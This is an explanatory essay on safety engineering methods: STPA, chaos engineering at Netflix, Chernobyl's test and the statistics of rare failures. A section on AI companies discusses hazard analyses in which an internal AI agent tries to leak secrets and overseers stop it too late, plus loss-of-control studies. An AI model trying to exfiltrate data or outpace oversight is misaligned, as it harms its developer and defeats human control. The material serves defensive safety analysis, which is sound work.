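Geddes gave Thomas and another MIT researcher, Blandine Antoine, a block diagram of the system without telling them about the malfunction. About three days later they returned a list of things that could make the system misbehave, and the actual cause was on it. Geddes told the committee that two standard methods, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), would not have revealed the cause. In FMEA, analysts assume that each part in turn fails and trace the effects upward.

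Thomas also said that everything had worked exactly as designed, but a committee member, Dennis Bley, pointed out that the steam valve had leaked. Thomas answered that the designers knew valves leak but had not realized that their protective logic would respond to a leak by shutting off the pump when the reactor needed it. An analyst using FMEA could have started from the leak, but would have found the problem only by comparing how fast the turbine sped up with how fast the valve opened.

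The trial is good evidence that people can find this kind of interaction in advance, and quickly. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because it concerned one malfunction and one of the two analysts was a leading developer of STPA. Geddes also stopped the analysts once they had found the cause, so the trial didn't establish how many other items on their list were real problems. A plant with time to fix only ten faults might get little use from a list of several hundred possible ones, even if the right one was on it.

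According to a later summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the EPRI team reported that no single method was enough and that analysts had to combine several, including STPA, event trees and two kinds of FMEA.

### Other comparisons

Leveson and Thomas, developers of STPA, make a much stronger claim in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). They write that in many comparisons with fault trees, FMEA and similar methods, STPA always found every causal scenario the older methods had found and many more, often involving software or no failure. Yet in 2026 Leveson wrote that scientific evaluations and comparisons with traditional tools were only beginning, which describes the evidence better.

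Some of that evidence comes from outside her group. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) applied the method to the backup cooling system for the refueling pool at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. The analysis found all the scenarios that FMEA and a study of human error had identified. This suggests that engineers can switch to STPA without losing what the older methods catch, but it doesn't measure how many new scenarios they would find. A study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judged that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees at finding systemic causes, and it cited work by researchers independent of the method's developers.

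Another widely cited success is a trial on an American missile defense system. In Kim and Lundteigen's summary, two people worked for three months, and the deployment was then delayed by six months. The delay suggests that they found serious problems, but we can't tell from it whether two equally capable people using another method would have found them too.

A fair comparison would give several similarly skilled teams the same system and the same amount of time, without showing them the system's accident history. Someone outside the teams would then count the real problems each team found and missed, and its false alarms. The comparisons described here mostly cover what STPA found and contain much less information about false alarms or what it missed.

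### Applying STPA to AI companies

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to companies that build advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyzes a company that uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The main concern is that the agent might leak the company's secrets. One unsafe control action is the safeguards staff shutting the agent down too late after such an attempt. This could happen because managers want to finish an urgent project and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them, a problem that testing the AI model by itself would not reveal.

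Mylius found several causes that an earlier sketch of a safety case for the same situation had not covered, though the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. Mylius expects AI companies to object to the cost of STPA, and in reply cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found several defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

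Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to study a generic AI company whose coding agents can change its internal software. They applied STPA and two related methods. With STPA, they identified eight hazards, including safeguards that don't match what the current model can do. In one scenario, the oversight team correctly decides to stop an agent but acts too late, because approval takes too long or the warning is stuck in a queue.

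Their other methods turned up different problems. The public documents named somebody who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it, though such a person may exist without the company having said so. Carlucci and colleagues also noticed that the same policies determine the agent's permissions, the developers' coding standards, the rules for reviewing code and the thresholds for raising an alarm. If pressure to work faster loosens all of these a little, a dangerous change could pass every check, much as in a common-cause failure, even though no individual check had failed.

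These findings are plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed them inside a company. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data, and they call their results candidates, not a complete list. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find ways people could lose control of an AI system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues concentrated on a simple system in normal operation and did not fully address systems with several AI agents, with no single controller, or with AI that modifies its own training. They consider it an open question whether the approach would work for artificial general intelligence.

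### How short is the list of hazards?

The system-safety reply to Perrow depends on hazards being much easier to list than scenarios. That is plainly true of train doors, which have three hazards and no obvious limit on the reasons a door might open at the wrong moment. It is less clear for an AI company. Carlucci and colleagues listed eight hazards and Mylius listed 18, although both studied AI agents working inside a developer.

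The difference is partly a matter of definition. Several of Mylius's hazards, such as the agent opening an unauthorized channel to an outside service, would count as scenarios if the hazard were defined as secrets leaving the company. Analysts can always shorten a list by describing the hazards more broadly. "The AI system does something harmful" would cover everything, but an engineer could not design an interlock against it. A hazard is useful only if it is broad enough to cover scenarios nobody has imagined and specific enough for somebody to detect or prevent it.

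STPA also doesn't guarantee that analysts will find all the hazards. Mylius started from a set of hazards and assumed that an earlier study of threats had supplied them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts, working from the same documents, would probably draw different control structures and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for methods of this kind, whose purpose is to make such judgments open to inspection. That is an advantage over an unstructured discussion, but it doesn't show that the list of hazards is complete.

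Software can enforce completeness only within the part of the analysis that somebody has already defined. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that uses language models to carry out STPA. For every control action, the program creates a blank for each of the four ways the action could be unsafe. The model has to fill the blank or explain why that case doesn't apply, so it can't skip one by accident. In tests with models from five vendors, the program listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. However, the model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure freely. If it leaves out a controller, the program creates no blanks for that controller's actions.

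Results depend on the analyst's skill even when the procedure is the same. Tetteh and colleagues had the program analyze itself and checked the result for eight principles for governing such tools, such as keeping a log of every call to a model. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered all eight, while a weaker pair recovered three. The check only searched for matching words, so it may have missed ideas that the weaker models phrased differently. Still, the gap is large, and human analysts presumably vary in skill too.

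Knowing the hazard may not be enough either. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helped decide which American patients should receive extra care. It used each patient's past medical costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had spent far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias, but they missed how it would arise because it came from their own choice of measure.

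The developers might have found the bias without first guessing its cause if they had compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score actually were. This check requires measuring illness directly, which is more work than using costs.

Leveson observes that most accidents follow a change that undermines an assumption the design depended on. As a partial answer to scenarios that analysts miss, she proposes that analysts write down their assumptions and that operators watch for signs that one no longer holds. At EPRI's plant, the designers had assumed that the turbine would start from rest, and a speed gauge in the control room would have shown that it hadn't. This approach helps only with assumptions that people know they are making.

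### What simpler designs cost

Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers have reasons for choosing complex, tightly coupled designs, because these often do more or work more efficiently. They think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they give no figures for what would be lost.

Removing the turbine's protective function would have prevented the interaction that stopped the pump, but a leaking valve could then have let the turbine spin out of control. Geddes suggested giving priority to a genuine demand for water, which would protect the reactor at some risk to the turbine and add a little more logic. An AI company has a similar choice. It could hold every change an agent makes until a person has examined it, which would avoid acting too late but lose much of the speed the company uses the agent for.

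Engineers can estimate the risks on each side of such a choice, but they can't decide for everyone how much risk is acceptable. Dulac and colleagues call such questions "trans-scientific", a term they borrow from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

Sometimes a hazard is well known but nobody can find an affordable way to remove it. NASA had known for two decades that foam came off the space shuttle's fuel tank during launch, and every attempt to fix the problem had failed. Foam was one of many open problems. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of them with backups, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force that allowed the shuttle to fly before engineers had completely resolved a problem. Dulac and colleagues think NASA would never have launched if it had waited until it understood everything.

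## What does causing failures on purpose reveal?

Engineers can test a system before they fully understand it by breaking parts of it on purpose and watching what happens. This practice, called fault injection, requires them to choose a fault but not to predict its effects. They can therefore discover interactions that nobody had thought of, but only those triggered by the faults they inject.

### From memory errors to Chaos Monkey

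Early fault injection techniques imitated hardware faults by altering the state of a processor or its memory, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Later tools injected faults into software running across many computers, for example by losing, delaying or corrupting its messages. Many of these faults are too rare, or depend too much on timing, to wait for them to happen naturally. Researchers now also imitate hardware faults in AI agents. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes 6,814 runs of such agents. In most of them, researchers flipped two bits in one of the model's numerical weights and left the error there for the whole task.

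The streaming company Netflix began causing failures in its own service while customers were using it. According to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025), it published an account of its tools for doing this in 2011, including Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down virtual servers at random. Chaos Monkey runs only in working hours so that engineers can respond quickly, according to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017). The aim was mainly to change how people designed software, rather than to find particular bugs. Engineers who knew that any server might shut down on any weekday came to build services that could survive it. Netflix also ran monthly exercises called Chaos Kong, which imitated the loss of an entire Amazon region by sending that region's customers to other regions.

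The Netflix engineers named the wider practice chaos engineering. They experimented on the live service partly because they couldn't reproduce all of it elsewhere, and partly because even a full copy would differ from the original, at least in that simulated customers behave differently from real ones. Some of the failures they had seen involved two services at once. In one, an overloaded server answered more and more slowly, and a program waiting for it kept adding requests to a queue with no size limit until it ran out of memory and failed too.

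### One experiment, step by step

Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, use the example of a service that remembers where each customer stopped watching a video. They call it "bookmarks". If it fails, customers should still be able to watch, though they may have to start from the beginning. An experiment to check this goes as follows:

1. Engineers choose a measure of normal service. Netflix counts how many videos customers start each second, which rises and falls predictably over a day.
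2. They predict that the measure will hold, so customers without bookmarks will start about as many videos as customers with it.
3. The test platform picks 1% of customers at random to receive the fault and another 1% as a control group. The service that calls bookmarks runs on 180 servers, and each group gets its own copy of that service on two servers.
4. The platform attaches an instruction to every request from the first group, so that any call to bookmarks returns an error.
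5. It compares the two groups' video starts, and also the health of their servers.
6. If the first group does much worse, the platform stops the experiment early.

Both groups use the small copies, so a problem with the copies should affect both groups equally. Netflix also limited concurrent experiments to a combined 5% of the traffic in any region, and ran them only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.

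The engineers have to name a hazard (customers can't watch) and a fault that might lead to it, but they don't have to describe how. If customers stop watching for a reason nobody imagined, the count of video starts will still fall.

One experiment found a problem of this kind by adding about 900 milliseconds to a call. The calling program had a limited number of threads, each able to wait for only one answer at a time. If it had ten threads, the usual number, and a call normally took 50 milliseconds, the delay would cut its capacity from 200 calls a second to about ten. In the experiment, all the threads were busy, and the program began rejecting calls. For a while it used its fallback, a substitute response, for every request, although the slow service was still answering. The engineers fixed the problem by shortening the time limit on calls, which had been too long for so few threads.

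Basiri and colleagues report finding several wrong time limits, and some services that mattered more than their owners had intended. They don't estimate how many outages these findings prevented. They also found some inconsistent time limits without injecting any fault, just by collecting the settings on one page, so a careful look at the design would have been enough to find those.

### A fallback that passes its test

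A fallback that is harmless on its own can still bring down another service. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues mention a service A that gets data from a service B through a cache, which stores recent responses. If the cache fails, A requests the data directly from B. They write that this increases the load on B but does not affect customers in the short term. Whether customers are unaffected depends on how much spare capacity B has.

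Suppose A makes 10,000 requests a second and the cache answers 95% of them, so B receives 500. B can handle 2,000. The fallback works for any single request. But if the cache fails for every request, B receives all 10,000, five times as many as it can handle, and every other service that relies on B is affected too.

| Share of A's requests that lose the cache | Requests reaching B each second |
|---|---|
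| None | 500 |
| 1% | 595 |
| 5% | 975 |
| 16% | 2,020 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

An experiment on 1% of customers would pass, and so would one at Netflix's 5% limit. A's test servers get the full effect of the fault, because every request they handle has lost the cache. But B also serves all the other customers, so its load barely rises. Experiments on a small share of traffic are therefore good for finding trouble in the program that calls a failed service, as with the threads, but not for finding an overload further along.

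Engineers who watched B could still work out the danger by scaling the 95 extra requests at 1% up to 9,500 at full scale, but they would need a reason to look at B. The real figure might be higher, because retries could turn the overload into a metastable failure.

### Working back from success

Someone also has to decide which faults to inject. Random choices rarely produce a damaging combination, and relying on experts' intuition requires many experts. In 2015 Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein proposed lineage-driven fault injection. The method starts from a successful result and chooses "only those failures that could have affected a known good outcome", as they write in a passage quoted in MaisonBisson's *Improving automated fault injection*.

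Suppose a system has saved a customer's file on two computers. Either copy is enough, so the only test worth running is to fail both. Failing just one can't lose the file, and neither can failing a third computer that played no part in saving it. In general, the method traces everything that contributed to a good outcome, looks for a set of faults that would block every known route to it, and injects them. If the outcome still occurs, the system must have had another route, which the method records before working out a new set of faults.

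The 2015 prototype simulated programs written in a special language. If it found no failure within set limits on run length and allowed faults, it could certify that none existed within those limits, much as a model checker can. *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) reports that the prototype found bugs in well-known protocols and in Kafka, a widely used messaging system, with far fewer runs than random fault injection.

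They then adapted the method to Netflix's live service and tried it on the request that starts the Netflix app and loads a customer's first list of videos. This request involves dozens of services and hundreds of points that could fail. Trying every combination would have taken about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. The method covered these combinations in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from streaming, several of which required more than one fault.

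One early experiment disabled a cache that held the list of videos. Customers noticed nothing, because the system assembled the list from several other services instead. After that, the method disabled that cache only in combination with part of its replacement, which ruled out a huge number of useless experiments.

The comparison with 2¹⁰⁰ overstates the method's advantage, since nobody would have tried every combination. A more useful comparison would be with the number of random experiments, or experiments chosen by Netflix's own engineers, needed to find the same 11 failures. Still, finding combinations of faults in so few attempts is good evidence against Perrow's suggestion that there are too many combinations for any search to succeed. Most combinations cannot affect the outcome, and a record of how the system succeeds is enough to identify those that can.

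The search covered one type of request and only the kinds of fault that Netflix's tools could inject. It also did not account for the order of events. Alvaro and Andrus's talk slides, *monkeys in lab coats ii*, list different timings as future work.

### Experiments planned by language models

Choosing and interpreting experiments takes skilled people. Few teams at Netflix used the test platform when they had to design their own experiments. When the company generated experiments automatically, engineers still had to check each apparent weakness by hand. Alvaro and Tymon argue in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that ordinary users need tools that choose the faults for them.

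Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, used language models to automate the whole process. Their system, ChaosEater, defines normal behavior, proposes a failure scenario such as a surge of shoppers, writes the tests, injects the faults and changes the configuration if the service fails. They ran it five times on a web server they had set never to restart after a crash, and five times on an online shop they had left with a single copy of the front end. ChaosEater fixed the server's weakness in all five runs and the shop's in four. Each run cost $0.21 on the server and $0.84 on the shop, and took less than half an hour.

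This shows that such experiments can be very cheap. It is weak evidence that language models can find surprising interactions, because a reader could have spotted both weaknesses in the configuration files without breaking anything. But Kikuta and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably do better. They also kept ChaosEater away from live systems for security reasons.

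### Breaking an AI agent's tools

Researchers have recently used fault injection to test AI agents, usually by altering what an agent receives from its tools, from other agents or from its underlying model. Agents seem to cope much better with obvious faults than with subtle ones. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent setups passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of those in which it returned poor data.

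Tan and colleagues found something similar with their test kit, AgentChaos. Replies that were cut short or empty spread silently and did more harm than faults that looked more severe. They were also the hardest to diagnose, and shortened replies were diagnosed correctly only 4.3% of the time. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) likewise reports that language models were poor at naming and locating injected faults from records of an agent's run.

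Zhou and colleagues interfered with messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. About 21% of the failures they could fully trace gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, but this rose to 76% when part of a message was missing. The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the choice of model. Agents in a flat arrangement completed 53% of their tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3% in a chain or a hierarchy, mostly because they had another route to the missing information. A backup route didn't help with common-cause failures, where the same fault reached every source of the information.

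A bigger model doesn't necessarily cope better, either. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) modeled their faults on problems people had reported with real tools, using 57,240 discussion threads. The faults cut agents' average score from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. The drop is less alarming given that about 91% of the injected faults were permanent, since even an excellent agent may be unable to finish a task if the only tool for it is permanently broken. Both models are also much weaker than the best now available.

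Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied an agent that crashes just as it changes something, such as a support ticket. When it restarts, it may not know whether the change went through. Without safeguards, the agent's software repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases. With a full set of safeguards, including a log and a check of the ticket system after a crash, it never repeated the action. But Perrow's suspicion of safety devices was partly justified. The full system did not count an action as finished without stored evidence, so when Xu made evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 cases remained unresolved. It also ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version.

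*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reports success after failing to change a flight reservation. An agent that then tells the customer the flight has changed may have ignored the unchanged reservation, or may not have looked at it yet. In 44 runs, the agent relied on an injected falsehood and contrary evidence appeared at some point, but in only 17 did the evidence appear before the agent first used the false information. Counting all 44 as failures to heed evidence would therefore blame the agent in some runs for what Perrow called retrospective errors, which are errors only in hindsight.

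### Faults nobody injects

Netflix tested what would happen if one of its services returned errors, and the rest of the system coped well. Later it had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs used to find them. The test tool could simulate errors and delays but not a missing address, the same kind of fault that made DynamoDB unreachable in 2025. Iannillo and colleagues' method draws faults from incident reports, so testers depend less on their own imagination, but it adds only faults that have already happened somewhere.

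Automation can further narrow which failures get tested. Netflix's automatic experiments skipped any service that lacked a fallback or was already known to affect customers, because making it fail would do obvious harm. They mostly tested places where engineers expected the system to survive. This is sensible on a live service, but it means the program didn't test the most fragile parts.

Even the right kind of deliberate fault can miss a failure that depends on rare timing. Delaying one of Amazon's Enactors between its check and its change to the directory might have exposed the collision that began the 2025 outage, but a delay at almost any other moment would have revealed nothing. A fault may also go unnoticed because it affects too few people. If it stops every customer with one unusual brand of television from watching, the total number of videos started will hardly change.

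Experiment results also go out of date. Netflix's engineers changed its software and settings hundreds of times a day, and Basiri, Behnam and colleagues wrote that their confidence in past experiments therefore declined over time. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* now recommends fault injection experiments on AI agents at least monthly. If a service changes every hour, even a monthly experiment mostly tests a version that will soon be replaced.

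### The test at Chernobyl

A live test can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 during a test of a safety measure. According to Nuclear Engineering International, engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps after the plant lost its electricity supply.

The plan called for a reactor power of 700 megawatts. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by its nuclear safety advisory group, the power fell to 30 megawatts during the preparations and the operators couldn't bring it back to the planned level. They changed the plan on the spot and began the test at 200 megawatts, with almost all the control rods pulled out.

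In that state, extra steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced more heat and therefore more steam. The emergency rods could also speed up the reaction. Each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, briefly speeding up the reaction there. The advisory group thought this was probably a decisive factor, so the emergency shutdown may have helped destroy the reactor.

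People at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the flaw in the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but nobody made them, apparently because many people thought the conditions needed to trigger the flaw would never occur. As at Three Mile Island, somebody had foreseen an essential part of the accident.

The advisory group acknowledged that nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that the slowing turbine did not contribute to it. If so, the condition the engineers were testing was harmless, and the danger came from the state they had put the reactor in for the test.

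### When a live test could kill

Netflix can experiment on customers because the worst likely result is that some of them can't watch a film for a while. Running an experiment on only 1% of customers limits the harm even if engineers can't predict what will go wrong, unless the failure spreads through a shared service. Engineers can't expose 1% of a reactor core to a fault and keep another 1% as a control group. Stopping the test early may not help either, because a reaction that is already accelerating can continue after the test ends.

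Where a failure could kill people, analysis and independent review have to come before any test. The IAEA group thought a competent review of the Chernobyl design would surely have exposed its flaws. It also wanted operators to follow test procedures strictly and, if a procedure didn't work as planned, to stop while others evaluated any change. The Chernobyl operators departed from their procedure and continued the test without that evaluation.

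Engineers can inject faults into a computer model, a training simulator or equipment disconnected from anything dangerous. They can also test a standby system when it isn't needed. The pump in EPRI's trial of STPA first shut itself off during a routine test, which revealed an interaction that its designers had missed. But a simulator contains only the interactions that its builders knew about, and a part tested alone cannot interact with the rest of the plant. These tests are much safer than a live experiment because they leave out some of the interactions that engineers could discover in one.

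Minor incidents can reveal some of what deliberate tests miss. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse tested a real plant and its operators in a way no engineer would have been allowed to, and it gave the manufacturer 18 months to warn other plants before the accident at Three Mile Island.

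## How much can a safe record say about failures not yet seen?

The Davis-Besse incident was informative because something went wrong. Usually nothing goes wrong, and the people who run a system then cite its clean record as evidence that it is safe. We can calculate how strong that evidence is, and for very rare failures it is surprisingly weak.

### The rule of three

If a system has a chance p of failing on each trial, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate the system would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through them all. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

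By this rule, the carrier *Enterprise*'s clean record over 250,000 landings is good evidence that setting errors destroy an aircraft less than about once in 83,000 landings. Even if no American nuclear plant had suffered core damage before the Three Mile Island accident, the plants' roughly 400 reactor-years of operation would have been compatible with core damage as often as once every 133 reactor-years.

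Aviation authorities set a much stricter requirement, commonly expecting less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But demonstrating this rate by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for a single unit or 340 years for 1,000 units running side by side.

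### Testing software that lives depend on

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli examined and rejected ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One was the reliability growth model, which predicts a program's reliability from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes before its chance of failing in a ten-hour flight fell to one in a billion. Waiting for the last of those bugs to appear would take about another 340,000 years.

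They had the same objection to voting among separately written versions of a program. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for a century and probably never see it happen. Engineers who assumed independence would then overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 1,000. Knight and Leveson could detect joint failures in their experiment only because some of their programs failed fairly often.

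According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the same person would first need to see a billion. The developer's past successes don't help much. On similar assumptions, a method that has produced ten good products out of ten still has a 1 in 12 chance of producing a bad one next.

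They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A thousand such faults would together cause an error about every five years, yet fixing any one of them would make almost no difference to that rate.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built software this reliable, they would not know it until the software had been used a great deal. One remedy they discuss is to design the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such software. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

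Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had allowed much longer simulated tests, but the results then depended more on whether the simulation was accurate. Reliability requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to be 100 times as reliable as the one at Sizewell B, a plant from 20 years earlier. They also denied ever setting a numerical limit for all software, since some programs are only a few lines long and others help to run a country's air traffic control.

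### Estimating the share of surprises

An analyst can also use a log of incidents to estimate how likely the next incident is to be of a new type. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German codes during the Second World War. The analyst counts the incidents whose type appears only once in the log and divides by the total number of incidents. If 30 of 200 incidents are the only ones of their type, the chance that the next one will be of a new type is about 15%.

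If we remove one incident at random from the log, its type will be missing from the other 199 only if it was the sole example, which is true for 30 of the 200. The next incident to occur has roughly the same chance of being a type not already in the log.

The Good-Turing estimate predicts how often new types of incident will occur, but not how severe they will be. It also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents. If the log describes each one down to the individual valve and maintenance tag, all 200 may be unique, and the estimate is that the next will almost certainly be new. If the analyst sorts them by hazard, every type may have appeared many times, and the estimate falls to about zero. The same log could therefore support both Perrow, who expects unfamiliar scenarios, and Leveson, who thinks engineers can work from a short list of hazards. Even an estimate of zero does not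 rule out a hazard that arises once a century.

### When the record no longer applies

Both calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. The rule of three assumes that each trial has the same chance of failing, whatever happened in the others, and that someone notices every failure. The Good-Turing estimate allows some types of incident to be more common than others, but assumes that the probability of each type stays the same.

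A new environment breaks these assumptions even if the equipment stays the same. Downer (2017) mentions in *The Aviation Paradox* that much of the US Army's reliability data on its rifles lost its value in Vietnam, partly because of the humidity. The software that failed on the first Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

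A repaired system is a new system, so its old safety record may not fully apply. A bad fix can introduce a fault much worse than the one it removes, and gaining confidence in a fix requires running the system for a long time afterwards. Engineers reasonably carry over most of the old record after a small change, but they have to judge how much from the design, because the statistics can't determine it.

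### Starting with some confidence

Most people start with some confidence in a system, since they may have proved parts of it correct or it may be simple enough to check thoroughly. Bayesian inference combines this confidence with the operating record, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can supply these probabilities. People tend to judge probabilities well only if they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do.

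Their version of conservative Bayesian inference needs just one prior number, the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. If it does have such faults, the method assumes the failure rate that makes the final prediction most pessimistic.

Suppose engineers are 50% confident that a system in a car has no such faults, and a fleet of these cars then goes a year without a failure. If faulty software were almost certain to fail within a year, the clean year would show that there were no faults. If it hardly ever failed, next year would probably be fine too. The worst case is in between, where faulty software has about a 41% chance of getting through a year:

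1. Before the clean year, the chance that the software is faulty is 50%.
2. A clean year is certain if the software is fault-free and has a 41% chance if it isn't, so the chance that it is faulty falls to 29%.
3. The chance of another clean year is 71% + (29% × 41%), or about 83%.

Any other failure rate would give a higher figure. The same formula gives the minimum chance of no failures over longer periods, if the fleet stays the same size:

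| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |

By comparison, Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion would put the chance of operating without failure at 50% for the next year and only 9% for the next ten. As the period grows, the minimum falls toward the engineers' initial confidence, so long-term assurance comes mostly from that initial confidence.

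Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied a variant to self-driving cars. Proving very low accident rates by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles, and they argue that having good reasons to expect the design to be safe could help substantially.

The prior number is hard to justify. A proof like the one for the xv6 kernel could support a high number, unless the theorem leaves out something important, as that project's crash theorem once did. The method needs figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting them.

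Under this method, a single failure removes the main reason for optimism because it proves that the software was not fault-free. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that, under some starting assumptions, no amount of failure-free operation afterward restores the required confidence.

### Accidents from mistaken beliefs

Engineers can also be confident for good reasons and still be wrong. On April 28, 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane.

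Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a rupture. Metal straps divided the skin into ten-inch panels and were meant to turn a growing crack aside, so that a small flap would open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed that tiny cracks around the rivets could not grow to that length between inspections. But where salt water had corroded the joints between sheets of metal, many tiny cracks could form along one row of rivets and suddenly join into a crack longer than 40 inches.

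Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a false engineering belief that people had good reason to hold. He developed the idea in a 2010 paper and the 2011 article *737-Cabriolet*. Unlike a normal accident, it doesn't require several small failures to coincide. It is also likely to happen again until somebody corrects the belief, because every aircraft built on that belief has the same weakness. Downer expects such accidents mostly in highly innovative systems, where engineers have had less time to discover their mistakes.

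Downer goes too far in considering the Aloha accident unforeseeable even in principle. Engineers already knew that some early 737s had imperfect joints that led to cracks, and a test on an old, corroded fuselage might have shown the cracks joining. The official investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, although Aloha said it had met every requirement. Downer is convincing on the more modest point that engineers cannot distinguish a false belief backed by laboratory tests and decades of flying from a true one.

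This is a problem for the system-safety approach too. The straps were meant to control a known hazard whatever caused the first crack, as Leveson recommends, but they depended on the same mistaken belief about how cracks grow.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

New airliners turn out about as reliable as regulators predict, which is odd if tests can mislead engineers in this way. Downer attributes the accuracy of these predictions to experience in service, not to the tests and calculations that regulators officially rely on. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, so engineers discover and correct their mistaken beliefs. Confidence in a new model therefore depends largely on how its predecessors performed in service.

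The rule of three supports part of this explanation. If 10,000 similar airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would accumulate 30 million hours annually. That is plenty to measure how often they crash, but demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours for any single system would still take a century. By the same rule, even 400 identical reactors would have to run for 750 years without a core melt to show that such accidents happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, and real reactors are not identical.

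In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer extends the argument to other technologies that societies cannot allow to fail, including deep-water drilling platforms and nuclear deterrence systems. If he is right, aviation's success is poor evidence that regulators can predict the safety of a new reactor. Aviation also became safer partly by learning from crashes, which would be an unacceptable way to make nuclear weapons safer. And a safety record is evidence only about designs and practices that stay the same. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* called it ominous that such a simple, preventable error could endanger a flight.

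### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Companies that release language models also have to judge rare failures from small tests. They may try a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions a day. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 queries with no harmful answers is still compatible with three million harmful answers per billion queries.

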